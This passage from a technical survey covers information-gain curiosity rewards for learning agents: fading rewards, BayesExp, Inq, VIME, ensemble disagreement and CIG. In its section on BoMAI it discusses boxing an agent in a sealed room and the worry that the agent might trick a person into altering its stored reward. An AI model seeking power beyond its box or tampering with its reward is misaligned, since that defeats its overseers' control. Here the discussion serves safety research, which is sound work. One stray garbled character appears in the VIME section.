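Slowing the drift reduces the reward but doesn't end it. Cutting the drift's variance a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step, cuts the long-run gain per reading only tenfold, from about 0.05 nats to about 0.005. A reading also gains more if the agent has been away from the dish, because the weight has had time to change. After ten steps away, it gains 1.23 nats. An agent with several such dishes would therefore have a reason to keep cycling through them forever.

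This doesn't contradict the earlier proof. The rule that the weight takes a random step with variance 1 is a single fixed hypothesis. The agent has known this rule from the start, so it gains no information about it. The 0.48 nats are information about the weight's current value.

### Curiosity about laws and about passing states

Suppose a die is thrown repeatedly under a cup, and an agent already knows that the die is fair. Before the agent lifts the cup, each face has a probability of 1/6. Looking removes all of that uncertainty, a gain of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats about the hidden face, and the next throw restores it. An agent rewarded for learning hidden faces can therefore earn 1.79 nats per throw forever, even though it learns nothing about the die itself.

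Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the die is fair, and starts with a prior in which every set of six face probabilities is equally likely. With each throw, it then learns which face came up and something about the die's probabilities.

| Expected gain from one throw (nats) | First throw | After 600 throws, 100 of each face |
|---|---|---|
| About the die's probabilities (a law) | 0.34 | 0.004 |
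| About the hidden face (a passing state) | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The reward for the law fades much as it did for the stone, but the reward for the state does not, because it includes the randomness of the throw. On the first throw, 1.45 of the 1.79 nats of reward for the state come from this randomness, and the rest is information gained about the law.

Kandemir and Çelikok find the same split in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions both for the outcomes it prefers and for the information it expects to gain. Its standard objective has one term for information about the transition probabilities and another for information about the hidden state. If each observation identifies the state exactly, the state term for the next step is the predictive entropy. As the agent learns, that term approaches the entropy of the true transition, which is zero only if the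 world is deterministic.

A term that never fades can keep reducing the reward an agent earns. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments the state term makes the agent lose reward in proportion to the number of episodes, even if it knows all the transition probabilities and rewards from the beginning, because it keeps choosing the action with more varied results over the one with the higher reward.

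A designer can force such a bonus to shrink. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), an agent plays a series of matches and receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about hidden parameters and about the game's relics. Each part of the bonus has a weight that falls linearly from a chosen maximum in the first match to a chosen minimum in the last, regardless of what the agent has learned.

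KL-KSA and OPAX both reward an agent for what it learns about laws, so their rewards can fade even in a random world. That isn't always what a user would want. Once the agent understood the drift, it would get no more reward for checking the dish's weight, even if somebody needed to know the current value. A rescue robot has to find out where people are now, and knowing how people move isn't enough. A reward that returns whenever the agent's knowledge goes out of date is useful for such tasks.

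Whether an unknown counts as a fixed law or a passing state depends on how the designer writes the hypotheses. The layout of a maze is a fixed law for an agent that always stays in one maze, but a passing state for an agent that gets a new maze every morning, like the coin with a new bias each day. An agent could also treat all future throws of the die as a single unknown, an endless sequence of faces. Every particular sequence then has a prior probability of zero, and each throw reveals one more term. The reward stays constant, as it did for the number whose binary digits arrived one at a time.

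### When the agent keeps adding hypotheses

Uncertainty can also return because the agent changes its list of hypotheses while the world stays the same. Practical agents have a reason to do this, because an agent with a short list can find the best hypothesis on it and still have more to learn about the world. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, point out that replacing a continuous belief with M neural networks reduces exploration to finding out which network is right. The agent can gain at most ln M nats in total from this, and a single observation can provide all of it. With ten networks the limit is 2.3 nats, about as much as the first 99 readings of the stone would provide. After that the agent gets no more reward, even though further readings could still reveal more decimal places.

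Suppose an agent has settled on one hypothesis, but every morning it thinks of a rival, gives it a probability of 10 per cent and tests it conclusively by evening. The agent's uncertainty about each rival has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so it expects to gain that much information every day, or about 119 nats a year. If every rival turns out to be false, the agent still earns a KL gain of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats a day, so the reward never fades even though the world is fixed and the agent was right from the start.

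The proof for countable lists doesn't cover this agent, because every morning the agent raises a weight from zero, which Bayes' rule never does. An ideal Bayesian would have put all the rivals in its prior before the first observation. Their probabilities could then have summed to at most 1, so all but finitely many would have been tiny.

An agent that invents its hypotheses as it goes can get much the same effect by giving later ones lower starting probabilities. If the first rival gets 10 per cent and each new one gets half as much as the last, the expected information gains total only about 0.79 nats over the agent's lifetime. But the agent becomes steadily harder to persuade. A hypothesis invented on the twentieth morning starts with a probability of about one in five million, so even if it is true, the agent needs strong evidence before believing it.

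## Does a vanishing reward make the agent stop exploring?

A fading reward changes what an agent does only if the agent's decision rule depends on the size of the reward. KL-KSA's rule doesn't, because it picks the plan with the highest expected information gain, and that plan stays the same if every gain becomes a million times smaller.

If button B has landed heads ten more times than tails, the odds on heads-heavy are about 3.5 billion to one, and another press has an expected gain of about 7 × 10^(−10) bits. Button A still has an expected gain of zero, so KL-KSA presses B, just as it did at the start. Both of B's possible coins give every result a positive probability, so no run of tosses can rule out either coin, and B's expected gain never reaches zero. With only these two buttons, KL-KSA presses B forever. It becomes indifferent only if every plan has an expected gain of exactly zero,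 and its behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. On a real computer, the differences in expected gain would eventually become smaller than the rounding errors.

### When another reward competes

Most practical agents also have a task, and the size of the information gain matters once there is a task reward to compare it with. Suppose the agent can either press B or do a job that gives a fixed reward per step. It values one bit of information as much as one unit of task reward, looks one step ahead and takes the better option. As the difference between the numbers of heads and tails grows, B's expected gain shrinks, eventually by a factor of about nine each time the difference increases by one. The agent switches to the job when B's expected gain drops below the job's reward.

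| Task reward per step | Lead at which the agent leaves B | Average number of presses | Chance that it favours the wrong coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | never presses B | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.7 | 0.14% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.015% |

This agent does stop exploring as its information-gain reward fades. Cutting the competing reward tenfold leads to only about one more press of B. Making every information gain a million times smaller would have the same effect as making the competing reward a million times larger, and the agent would never press B.

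However, a vanishing reward stops exploration only if the decline affects the agent's choices. VIME, which estimates information gain with a neural network, divides its bonus by an average of recent bonuses, and this cancels much of the decline.

The last column shows the downside of stopping. After the agent leaves, it gets no more evidence about B, so it never corrects a mistake. At a reward of 0.1, about one run in 82 ends with the agent permanently 98.8 per cent sure of the wrong coin.

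### How much curiosity is enough

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study this trade-off in active inference. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

β · (expected information gain) − (expected cost),

where β is a "curiosity coefficient" that sets how much cost a unit of information is worth. Their condition for sufficient curiosity is that at every step, β must be at least as large as the smallest available ratio of expected cost to expected gain. In other words, at least one action must offer information worth its cost.

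If B is the only informative action and each press carries a penalty of 0.1, β must be at least 0.19 for the first press. The minimum rises to 0.47 once one side leads by one toss, 3.3 at a lead of two, and 29 at a lead of three. Unless the penalty shrinks along with the information gain, no fixed β stays large enough forever.

For a discrete set of hypotheses, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently curious agent's expected weight on false hypotheses falls to ε within

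β_max · Ent(w) / (A · ε)

steps. Here β_max is the largest β the agent uses, and A measures how much higher the expected cost would be under the false hypotheses than under the true one. The proof limits the total gain by the entropy of the prior, so the result holds on average over truths drawn from that prior. A single truth that the agent considers unlikely could take much longer to learn. The theorem also needs A to be above zero. With a flat fee per press, the expected cost is the same whichever coin is behind the button, so A is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

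The bound also grows with β_max, so too much curiosity weakens the guarantee. A second theorem limits the agent's total regret (its accumulated shortfall from the best outcome) under the same condition, and that limit also grows with β_max. The practical advice from the two theorems conflicts. Li and colleagues suggest raising β for learning when the expected gain is small, but lowering it for optimization as the model becomes confident, which is usually when the expected gain is small.

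In their experiments, a middle range of β worked best. In one experiment, an agent chose where to measure a simulated chemical plume with sensors that saturate at high concentrations. Depending on the task, it had to locate the source, estimate the wind or identify which of several sources were active. The measurements were less informative in the later tasks, and these needed a larger β, but raising β too far made the estimates worse. Each setting had only five runs, and the error bars show a fifth of a standard deviation, so small differences between settings mean little.

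An agent can also seek information that doesn't help it earn reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) describes a choice between slot-machine arms that all carry the same amount of information, although the agent can easily tell that the third pays worse than the best. An agent that maximizes information gain pulls the third arm in proportion to the total number of pulls, while a good reward-seeker's pulls of that arm grow only with the logarithm of the total. The paper proposes a different measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and an agent learns to act optimally if and only if this measure tends to zero.

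### BayesExp: exploring above a threshold

Reward-maximizers such as AIXI may stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it never switches to 1. The discount factor is 0.9. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once and then acting on the result has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving 1 at step 1,000, the agent misses half the available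 reward from then on.

Leike reports that Orseau called this the "good enough effect". An agent must keep exploring forever to be sure of approaching the best possible value in every computable environment, because the world may change after it stops. Each period of exploration must also be long enough to cover the effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, so a reward that takes 300 steps to reach can still matter. An agent that explored for fewer than 300 steps at a time would never find it.

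BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian reward-maximizer. At each decision, it calculates how much information it would expect to gain by following KL-KSA's best plan over an effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows that plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one reward-maximizing step and checks again. A fixed threshold would allow only finitely many bursts on average, because each burst has an expected gain above the threshold and the total expected gain is finite. BayesExp's threshold therefore falls towards zero, so that even a small remaining gain eventually triggers a burst.

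The threshold must not fall too fast. Suppose it is 1/√t bits at step t, again with a discount factor of 0.99. By step one million, the threshold is 0.001 bits and a burst lasts about 690 steps. Each bit of total expected gain allows up to 1,000 bursts on average, which would take up to 69 per cent of the agent's time. By step ten billion, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. These figures use the agent's own beliefs, and the guarantee in the true environment is looser by the factor 1/w(μ). The theorem that Leike restates likewise requires the length of a burst divided by the threshold to grow more slowly than time.

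Under that condition BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its shortfall tends to zero on average. It can't be strongly asymptotically optimal, because it gives up reward for most of an effective horizon whenever it begins a long burst of exploration, and in some environments this keeps happening. Leike restates a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

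### Inq: exploring in proportion to the gain

Inq gets around this theorem by exploring at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about ten times in its first 10,000 steps. The number of explorations grows without limit, even though the probability of exploring at each step tends to zero.

An "expedition" of length m is a plan for the next m steps, including how to respond to each observation, that promises the most information over those steps. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including ones it could have begun earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

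ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · (expected gain of the expedition) },

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximizes expected reward. The first term in the brackets is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones and 1/1,100 for ten-step ones.

In the example with button B in the next room, the best one-step expedition is to press C, with an expected gain of 0.03 bits. The best two-step expedition is to go through the door and press B, with an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If η is 1, Inq starts the one-step expedition with probability 0.03 and the two-step expedition with probability 1/12. Once it is next to B, it starts the one-step expedition of pressing B with probability 1/2.

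Cohen and colleagues don't let Inq commit to an expedition, because being locked into long ones would make its expected reward plummet repeatedly. Inq is therefore very unlikely to complete a long expedition. At the cap, it completes a given three-step expedition once in about 47,000 attempts, and a ten-step one less than once in 10^30. Inq may take the same actions for other reasons, but the proof relies on these probabilities and so gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

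The total information gain is finite, so for any m, the expected gain from even the best m-step plan eventually becomes almost zero, and Inq's overall probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq's predictions about every m-step plan are then nearly correct, so it can compare the policy it considers best with the one that is actually best. Since it also follows the policy it considers best almost all the time, its value approaches the best possible with probability 1.

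This property is called strong asymptotic optimality, and Inq was the first agent proved to have it in all computable stochastic environments. The theorem requires realizability, a finite-entropy prior, and an effective horizon that stays bounded as the agent ages. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the result would fail with an unbounded horizon, because the agent might start caring about distant effects faster than it could learn about them.

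Even so, Inq never stops exploring permanently. When B's expected gain is 7 × 10^(−10) bits, Inq presses B on a one-step expedition about once in 1.4 billion steps. The gain stays at that level until B is pressed again, so Inq eventually presses it. Each additional heads makes the average wait about nine times longer.

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, an agent that picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. They used AIXIjs grids with a single rewarding tile and averaged the results over 50 runs. On a 10-by-10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp were again similar, but Inq beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse because it often picks a hypothesis that puts the rewarding tile beyond its six-step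 planning range, and then moves at random.

These grids had no traps, and exploring them well only required visiting new cells. The experiment is therefore evidence that Inq's rule works in practice, but not that strong optimality has any practical advantage over BayesExp's weaker guarantee.

### What can happen before the reward fades

An agent that explores according to how much information it expects to gain tends to explore most when it knows least, including about what could destroy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that waiting for exploration to become rare doesn't remove this danger. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. They apply this to the agent's own destruction. An agent has access to its destruction if situations keep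 arising in which some fixed course of action would destroy it with at least some minimum probability. They call an agent that has lost this access incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent has pulled a lever n times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays the maximum reward forever after pull n + 1. An agent that never pulled the lever again would do badly in that environment. Its guarantee covers every computable environment, so it must pull again. The same argument applies to every n and to any finite sequence of actions. If each pull has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 pulls and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving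 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get nearly maximal reward forever in the real world. The lemma holds for Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling even without this assumption. BayesExp and Thompson sampling have only the weaker kind of optimality, for which Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem. A fading reward makes dangerous trials rarer, but the agent still makes infinitely many of them, so the fading only delays the outcome. The theorem puts no limit on the delay, which could be extremely long.

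An agent can escape the theorem by giving up the guarantee, as the reward-maximizer does when it stops trying the uncertain action. Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. An agent would also escape if it could rule out the environments with a hidden jackpot from the start. The theorem doesn't cover KL-KSA, because KL-KSA doesn't seek reward, but it too would pull an unknown lever once it had little left to learn elsewhere.

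### Letting a mentor explore

BoMAI, a design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keeps the link between exploring and information gain but hands the exploring to a person. It works in episodes. At the start of each, it calculates the information it would expect to gain, about both the world and the mentor's policy, if a human mentor chose all the actions. The mentor takes over with probability

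p = min{1, η · (expected gain)}.

In the other episodes, BoMAI maximizes its reward for that episode according to its most probable model of the world.

The theorem on limited exploration bounds the expected sum of p² over all episodes, where p is the probability that the mentor takes over an episode. When the mentor takes over, the expected information gain is at least p/η, so each episode adds at least p²/η to the information BoMAI expects to collect. The expected sum of p² in the true environment is therefore at most η times the earlier limit on BoMAI's total information gain.

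Because the sum of p² over all episodes is bounded, p, the probability of a mentor episode, tends to zero, but the mentor may still be needed indefinitely. For example, if p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes would be about 14 in the first million and would grow without limit. If the squares add up to at most S, the expected number of mentor episodes among the first N is at most √(N · S). For S = 10, this is about 3,200 in the first million.

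S can be far larger than that. With 1,024 equally likely world models, 1,024 equally likely mentor policies and η = 1, S is about 21 million. Under the formula, the mentor could then act in all of the first 21 million episodes, and in up to a tenth of the first 2.1 billion.

Cohen and colleagues say the theorem means that p falls faster than 1/√i. That is true if p declines steadily, but the sum of its squares can stay finite even if p has rare spikes. For example, p could be 1/20 in episode 2^20 (about the millionth), which is roughly 50 times 1/√i. They note in the later journal version that the decline need not be uniform.

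Under the same assumptions, that the prior has finite entropy and the lists include the true world and the true mentor policy, BoMAI is guaranteed in the long run to collect at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Its safety depends on further assumptions. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. It should have no reason to seek power outside the room, because nothing that happens out there can affect the current episode's reward.

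But BoMAI might come to believe otherwise, for example that someone it has tricked could later alter the reward stored in the computer's memory. A model that predicts this could fit all the evidence so far. The prior therefore penalizes models that use a lot of memory during an episode. To prove that this works, Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model with this flaw needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, BoMAI eventually plans with harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They offer only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then, such as that BoMAI should learn early on that an open door means no more reward.

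The 2020 paper extends the idea to an agent without episodes, called Mentee, which hands over single steps to the mentor with a probability based on Inq's rule. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. It handed over about 7 per cent of its steps, while the three other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's large advantage over those three was to be expected, because its mentor knew where the traps were and they didn't. Its advantage over the mentor is more informative, because it could not have achieved that by imitation alone.

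A mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe only if the mentor is careful. Even then, Mentee can enter a trap while seeking reward, by generalizing badly from what it has seen.

Later work includes those mistakes in the guarantee. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then. The agent maximizes the product of these payoffs, including those from the period when it is still learning. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor overall while asking for help at a rate that tends to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reward in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. Both the agent's total regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than time. Regret here compares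 the agent with what was possible from the beginning, so an agent can't meet the guarantee by falling into a trap and then doing as well as it can from there. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, which the theory of universal agents does not assume.

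## Estimating information gain with neural networks

A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so an agent that uses one to make predictions doesn't have to try every action in every state. Trying every combination would be impossible in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot used in *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016). Its states and actions together have 26 dimensions, so a table that divided each dimension into ten parts would need 10^26 entries.

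Nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly to a network with thousands of adjustable numbers, or parameters, so practical methods estimate the information gain. The proofs that information gain fades are about the exact quantity. Neural methods weaken all three conditions those proofs need: an exact posterior, a model that can represent the true environment at least approximately, and beliefs that retain what the agent has learned.

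### How VIME computes its bonus

VIME (variational information maximizing exploration) uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The network is Bayesian, which means that it holds a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. VIME gives every parameter its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation s, and treats the parameters as independent. This "factorized" distribution, q, stands in for the true posterior. Training adjusts q to maximize

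(average log-probability of the stored data under q) − KL(q‖prior).

The first term grows as the predictions fit the data better, and the second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. If q could take any shape, the maximum would be at the exact posterior.

After each transition, the agent receives

task reward + η · KL(q after‖q before),

where η sets the strength of its curiosity. VIME can compute this gain only after seeing the result of an action. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions tend to bring high rewards.

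Finding the new q properly would mean retraining the network after every transition. VIME instead takes a single optimization step that uses curvature as well as slope. Let g be the slope for a parameter's mean, which measures how strongly the new transition pushes on it. The step moves the mean by λs²g, where λ is the step size, and the KL divergence is then approximately

½λ² Σ s²g²,

plus a similar term for each standard deviation. A parameter contributes most if the agent is uncertain about it and the transition pushes on it hard.

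The stone on the unreliable scale shows roughly how accurate this shortcut is. With a full step (λ = 1), the shortcut gives an average of 1.25 nats for the first reading, when the exact value is 0.35. For the tenth reading it gives 0.058 nats, when the exact value is 0.048. It overestimates large gains but is nearly right for small ones. VIME uses λ = 0.01, which makes all the bonuses 10,000 times smaller without changing their ratios.

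Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks in which an agent rarely finds a reward by accident. A car earned one point for escaping a valley, a cart for swinging a pole upright, and a running robot for moving forward more than five units. Over ten runs per task, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. On standard tasks with more frequent rewards, VIME usually sped up learning. Adding random noise to the reward did not, so the benefit didn't come just from disturbing the reward.

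In *VASE*, Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) tested VIME again on similar tasks, with 20 runs each, and compared it with their own bonus, which combines information gain with surprisal. VIME was best on the car task, but their method overtook it on a double pendulum and did better on the other three tasks with rare rewards. VIME was also much slower, because computing each bonus requires a gradient calculation through the network. On a lunar-landing task with plentiful rewards, no curiosity bonus made much difference. Together, these results show that an estimate of information gain can help an agent find a rare reward, but they leave open whether the estimate fades as the theory predicts.

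### Dividing by a running median

VIME computes its bonus by dividing the KL divergence by a typical recent value, the average of the median KL divergences over a fixed number of previous trajectories. This keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it can also keep the bonus from shrinking as the agent learns.

Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division "accomplishes the same effect" because the variance of the KL divergence tends to zero once the network has fully learned its environment. The拢 variance of the KL divergence does tend to zero, but the variance of the ratio need not. For the stone, the gain from the nth reading is approximately z²/(2n), where z is drawn from a standard Gaussian. For every n, z² has a mean of 1 and a median of about 0.455.

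| Reading | Average gain (nats) | Median of recent gains (nats) | Average bonus after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0023 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000023 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000023 | 2.2 |

The variance of the gain and the square of the median both fall in proportion to 1/n², so the variance of the ratio of gain to median stays the same, and so the agent gets as much reward for the millionth reading as for the hundredth.

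This matters for an agent that also has a task. If η is 1 and a job gives a reward of 1 per step, the agent would go on weighing the stone forever. If the job's reward were large enough to draw the agent away, the agent would soon learn almost nothing from its recent transitions. The divisor would shrink, and a tiny gain elsewhere would produce a large bonus. Caron and colleagues showed that the value of a policy with the bonus converges to its value for the task alone, but their result therefore doesn't apply to a bonus normalized in this way.

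To keep the bonus at a steady scale at the start and still let it fade, a designer could fix the divisor early in training or lower η over time. Houthooft and colleagues found that a wide range of η values worked on the car task, but too high a value made the agent put exploring before the task.

### Errors in the approximate posterior

A factorized posterior can make a bonus fade too soon, the opposite of the error that normalization can cause. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, each with a prior variance of 1, and the agent has only observed their sum, with a noise variance of 1. After 100 observations, the agent knows a + b accurately but knows little about a alone, which still has a variance of about 0.50. A factorized Gaussian can't represent the correlation between the two parameters, and the one that maximizes VIME's training objective gives each a variance of only 0.01.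 If another action would measure a alone with the same noise variance, its expected information gain is 0.20 nats, but the approximation gives it a bonus of only 0.005.

In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017) measured such errors on eight small regression datasets. They trained each method on 20 examples and compared its uncertainty about 100 new ones with that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. The correlation averaged 0.64 for a factorized Gaussian and 0.78 for one that models dependencies between parameters in the same layer. When they used the more accurate distribution in VIME, the agent explored more efficiently on all three tasks. They kept the policy-learning algorithm the same, so the better uncertainty estimates are the likely cause.

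However, more accurate estimates did not always lead to better choices of data. In a separate test, each method repeatedly chose the example with the highest expected information gain. On a dataset about concrete, even the near-exact reference ended with a larger prediction error when it chose examples this way (11.5) than when it chose at random (10.6). Learning more about a network's parameters does not necessarily make its predictions more accurate on a given test, especially if the network is a poor model of the data.

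VIME can also reward an agent repeatedly for the same information. It updates its network only after a batch of transitions, usually 5,000, and measures the gain from each one against the same earlier belief. If an agent spent its first batch weighing the stone, and VIME computed each gain exactly, the rewards would add up to about 1,730 nats before normalization, even though 5,000 readings provide only 4.3 nats of information. The proof that the total is limited doesn't apply here, because it requires each step to start from the belief that the previous step produced.

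### Disagreement between networks

Another approach avoids putting a distribution over parameters at all. It trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and treats each of these M networks as a hypothesis with probability 1/M. The expected information gain of an action is then

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

This is the formula for exact expected gain, with networks in place of the hypotheses ν. If one network predicted that button B's coin was heads-heavy and another that it was tails-heavy, their disagreement would be 0.531 bits, as before. The disagreement is zero once all the networks learn to make the same prediction. An agent can compute the disagreement for an action it is considering without updating any belief.

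Aubret and colleagues describe two ways of measuring how much several networks' predictions differ. MAX (Shyam and colleagues, 2019) compares the whole distributions that the networks predict, while Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) uses the variance of their predictions. Variance is simpler, and if the noise is the same everywhere, it ranks actions in the same order as information gain does for Gaussian beliefs. If the noise varies, the rankings can differ, because noisier observations reduce the same variance by less.

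Each network in an ensemble keeps the same probability while training changes its predictions, whereas Bayes' rule would shift probability between networks as evidence came in. The limit of ln M nats therefore applies only to a fixed set of networks, and every round of training produces a new set. No theorem limits the total bonus over the agent's lifetime. The bonus fades only if training brings the networks into agreement.

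The networks may also all make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent has never visited, because they have the same structure and learn from the same data. Their disagreement there is then zero, even though a visit would be informative.

Caron and colleagues checked whether disagreement fades in practice. They used Mountain Car with random noise added to the car's motion, and recorded several bonuses after every 64 steps. The disagreement of an ensemble fell towards zero, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off above zero. An agent acting at random collected the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether disagreement also fades for an agent that seeks out whatever its networks still disagree about.

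### Planning towards disagreement

An agent can compute disagreement before it acts, so it can use disagreement to plan. Caron and colleagues do this in an algorithm called PTS-BE (predictive trajectory sampling with Bayesian exploration). The agent has a model that predicts the next state and reward, which can be an ensemble, a Gaussian process or another Bayesian model. Starting from its current state, the agent simulates several trajectories, using its current policy to choose actions and the model to predict their results. At each simulated step it adds η times the expected information gain to the predicted reward, and it improves its policy on these trajectories. An informative state many steps away can therefore affect the policy before the agent has visited it. The agent stores every real transition and regularly updates the model with the stored data.

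In the noisy valley, the agent imagined ten trajectories of 100 steps each. It reached the goal within 1,000 real steps in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was uniform, and in 18 of 20 when the noise depended on the car's position and speed. With predictive entropy as the bonus, the same algorithm succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. An agent that received the information-gain bonus only after acting, as in VIME, never succeeded with uniform noise. Random actions covered less than 40 per cent of the possible states in the same time.

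In a set of simulated mazes, planning without the bonus didn't help much either. The method that combined the two was clearly faster in the harder mazes. It was also the only one of the four methods to reach the goal in both mazes that used a four-legged robot, although there the agent also got a reward to help it learn to walk.

Another test compared models on a chain of 50 states, with a tiny reward at one end and a large one at the other. PTS-BE did only slightly better with Gaussian processes, whose posterior is much closer to exact, than with ensembles. Every version of PTS-BE did better than a standard learning algorithm with VIME's bonus. On a task this simple, planning ahead seems to matter more than the quality of the posterior. The comparison also favours planning methods because it measures progress per real step, and PTS-BE needs much more computation for each step. Caron and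 colleagues say that simpler bonuses may be enough where data are easy to collect.

### Paying once for each lesson

Planning creates its own version of the problem with VIME's batches. If the agent scores every step of an imagined trajectory separately, a plan that visits the same puzzling corridor 15 times earns 15 full bonuses, although the first few visits would provide most of the information. Joseph and colleagues designed the conditional information gain reward, CIG, to correct this. For each imagined step it is

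ln(disagreement + noise − overlap).

Disagreement is the variance of the networks' predictions, summed over all dimensions of the state. Noise is the estimated variance of observations, summed the same way. Overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same trajectory would already have resolved.

In this example, a plan has two steps, each with a disagreement of 1, and the noise is 0.1. A step with nothing left to learn gets the lowest possible reward, ln 0.1. The table shows how far the CIG reward is above this minimum.

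| What the second step examines | Variance bonus, steps 1 and 2 | CIG above its floor, steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same gap as the first | 1 and 1 | 2.40 and 0.65 |
| An unrelated gap | 1 and 1 | 2.40 and 2.40 |

For the repeated step, the CIG figures are exactly twice the information gain from weighing one stone twice on a scale with a noise variance of 0.1. The formula therefore matches the Bayesian answer in a simple case, apart from a constant factor. However, the floor is not zero and can be negative. The floor doesn't affect the comparison between two plans of equal length, but if a designer added CIG to a task reward, it could affect when the agent chose to end an episode.

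A small ensemble also limits the estimate. The predictions of five networks can differ from their average in only four independent directions, so a strict calculation would count at most four separate things to discover in a whole trajectory. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the overall size and alignment of the disagreements at different steps. This raises the limit to 15 for a 15-step trajectory, but the result is no longer a strict upper bound on the information gain. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the agent stopped making progress early without this change, while removing the overlap term only slowed it down.

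They compared CIG with six other bonuses on twelve exploration tasks, with five runs per bonus on each task and no task reward. CIG had the highest overall score, and its estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was at least 79 per cent. In one maze, however, a bonus for visiting varied states led to twice as many successes as CIG. The comparison with Plan2Explore is the most useful because both methods used the same ensemble and training. In another maze, made of connected rooms, CIG led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. On a task with few arrangements to discover, Plan2Explore covered them all sooner. CIG's advantage over Plan2Explore was largest where consecutive steps tended to examine the same gap, as expected from its design.

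### Rewarding a language model's change of belief

A language model can also take the place of the Bayesian observer. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that receives a dataset but no research question, proposes hypotheses about the data, and writes and runs code to test them. Its reward is how much the language model's belief in a hypothesis changes when the model is given the results.

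To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. If k of n answers are "true" before the results, the prior is a Beta distribution (a standard distribution over an unknown probability) with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The system adds the answers from after the results to these counts to form the posterior. The KL divergence from prior to posterior is the Bayesian surprise. The search counts a hypothesis as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 0.5.

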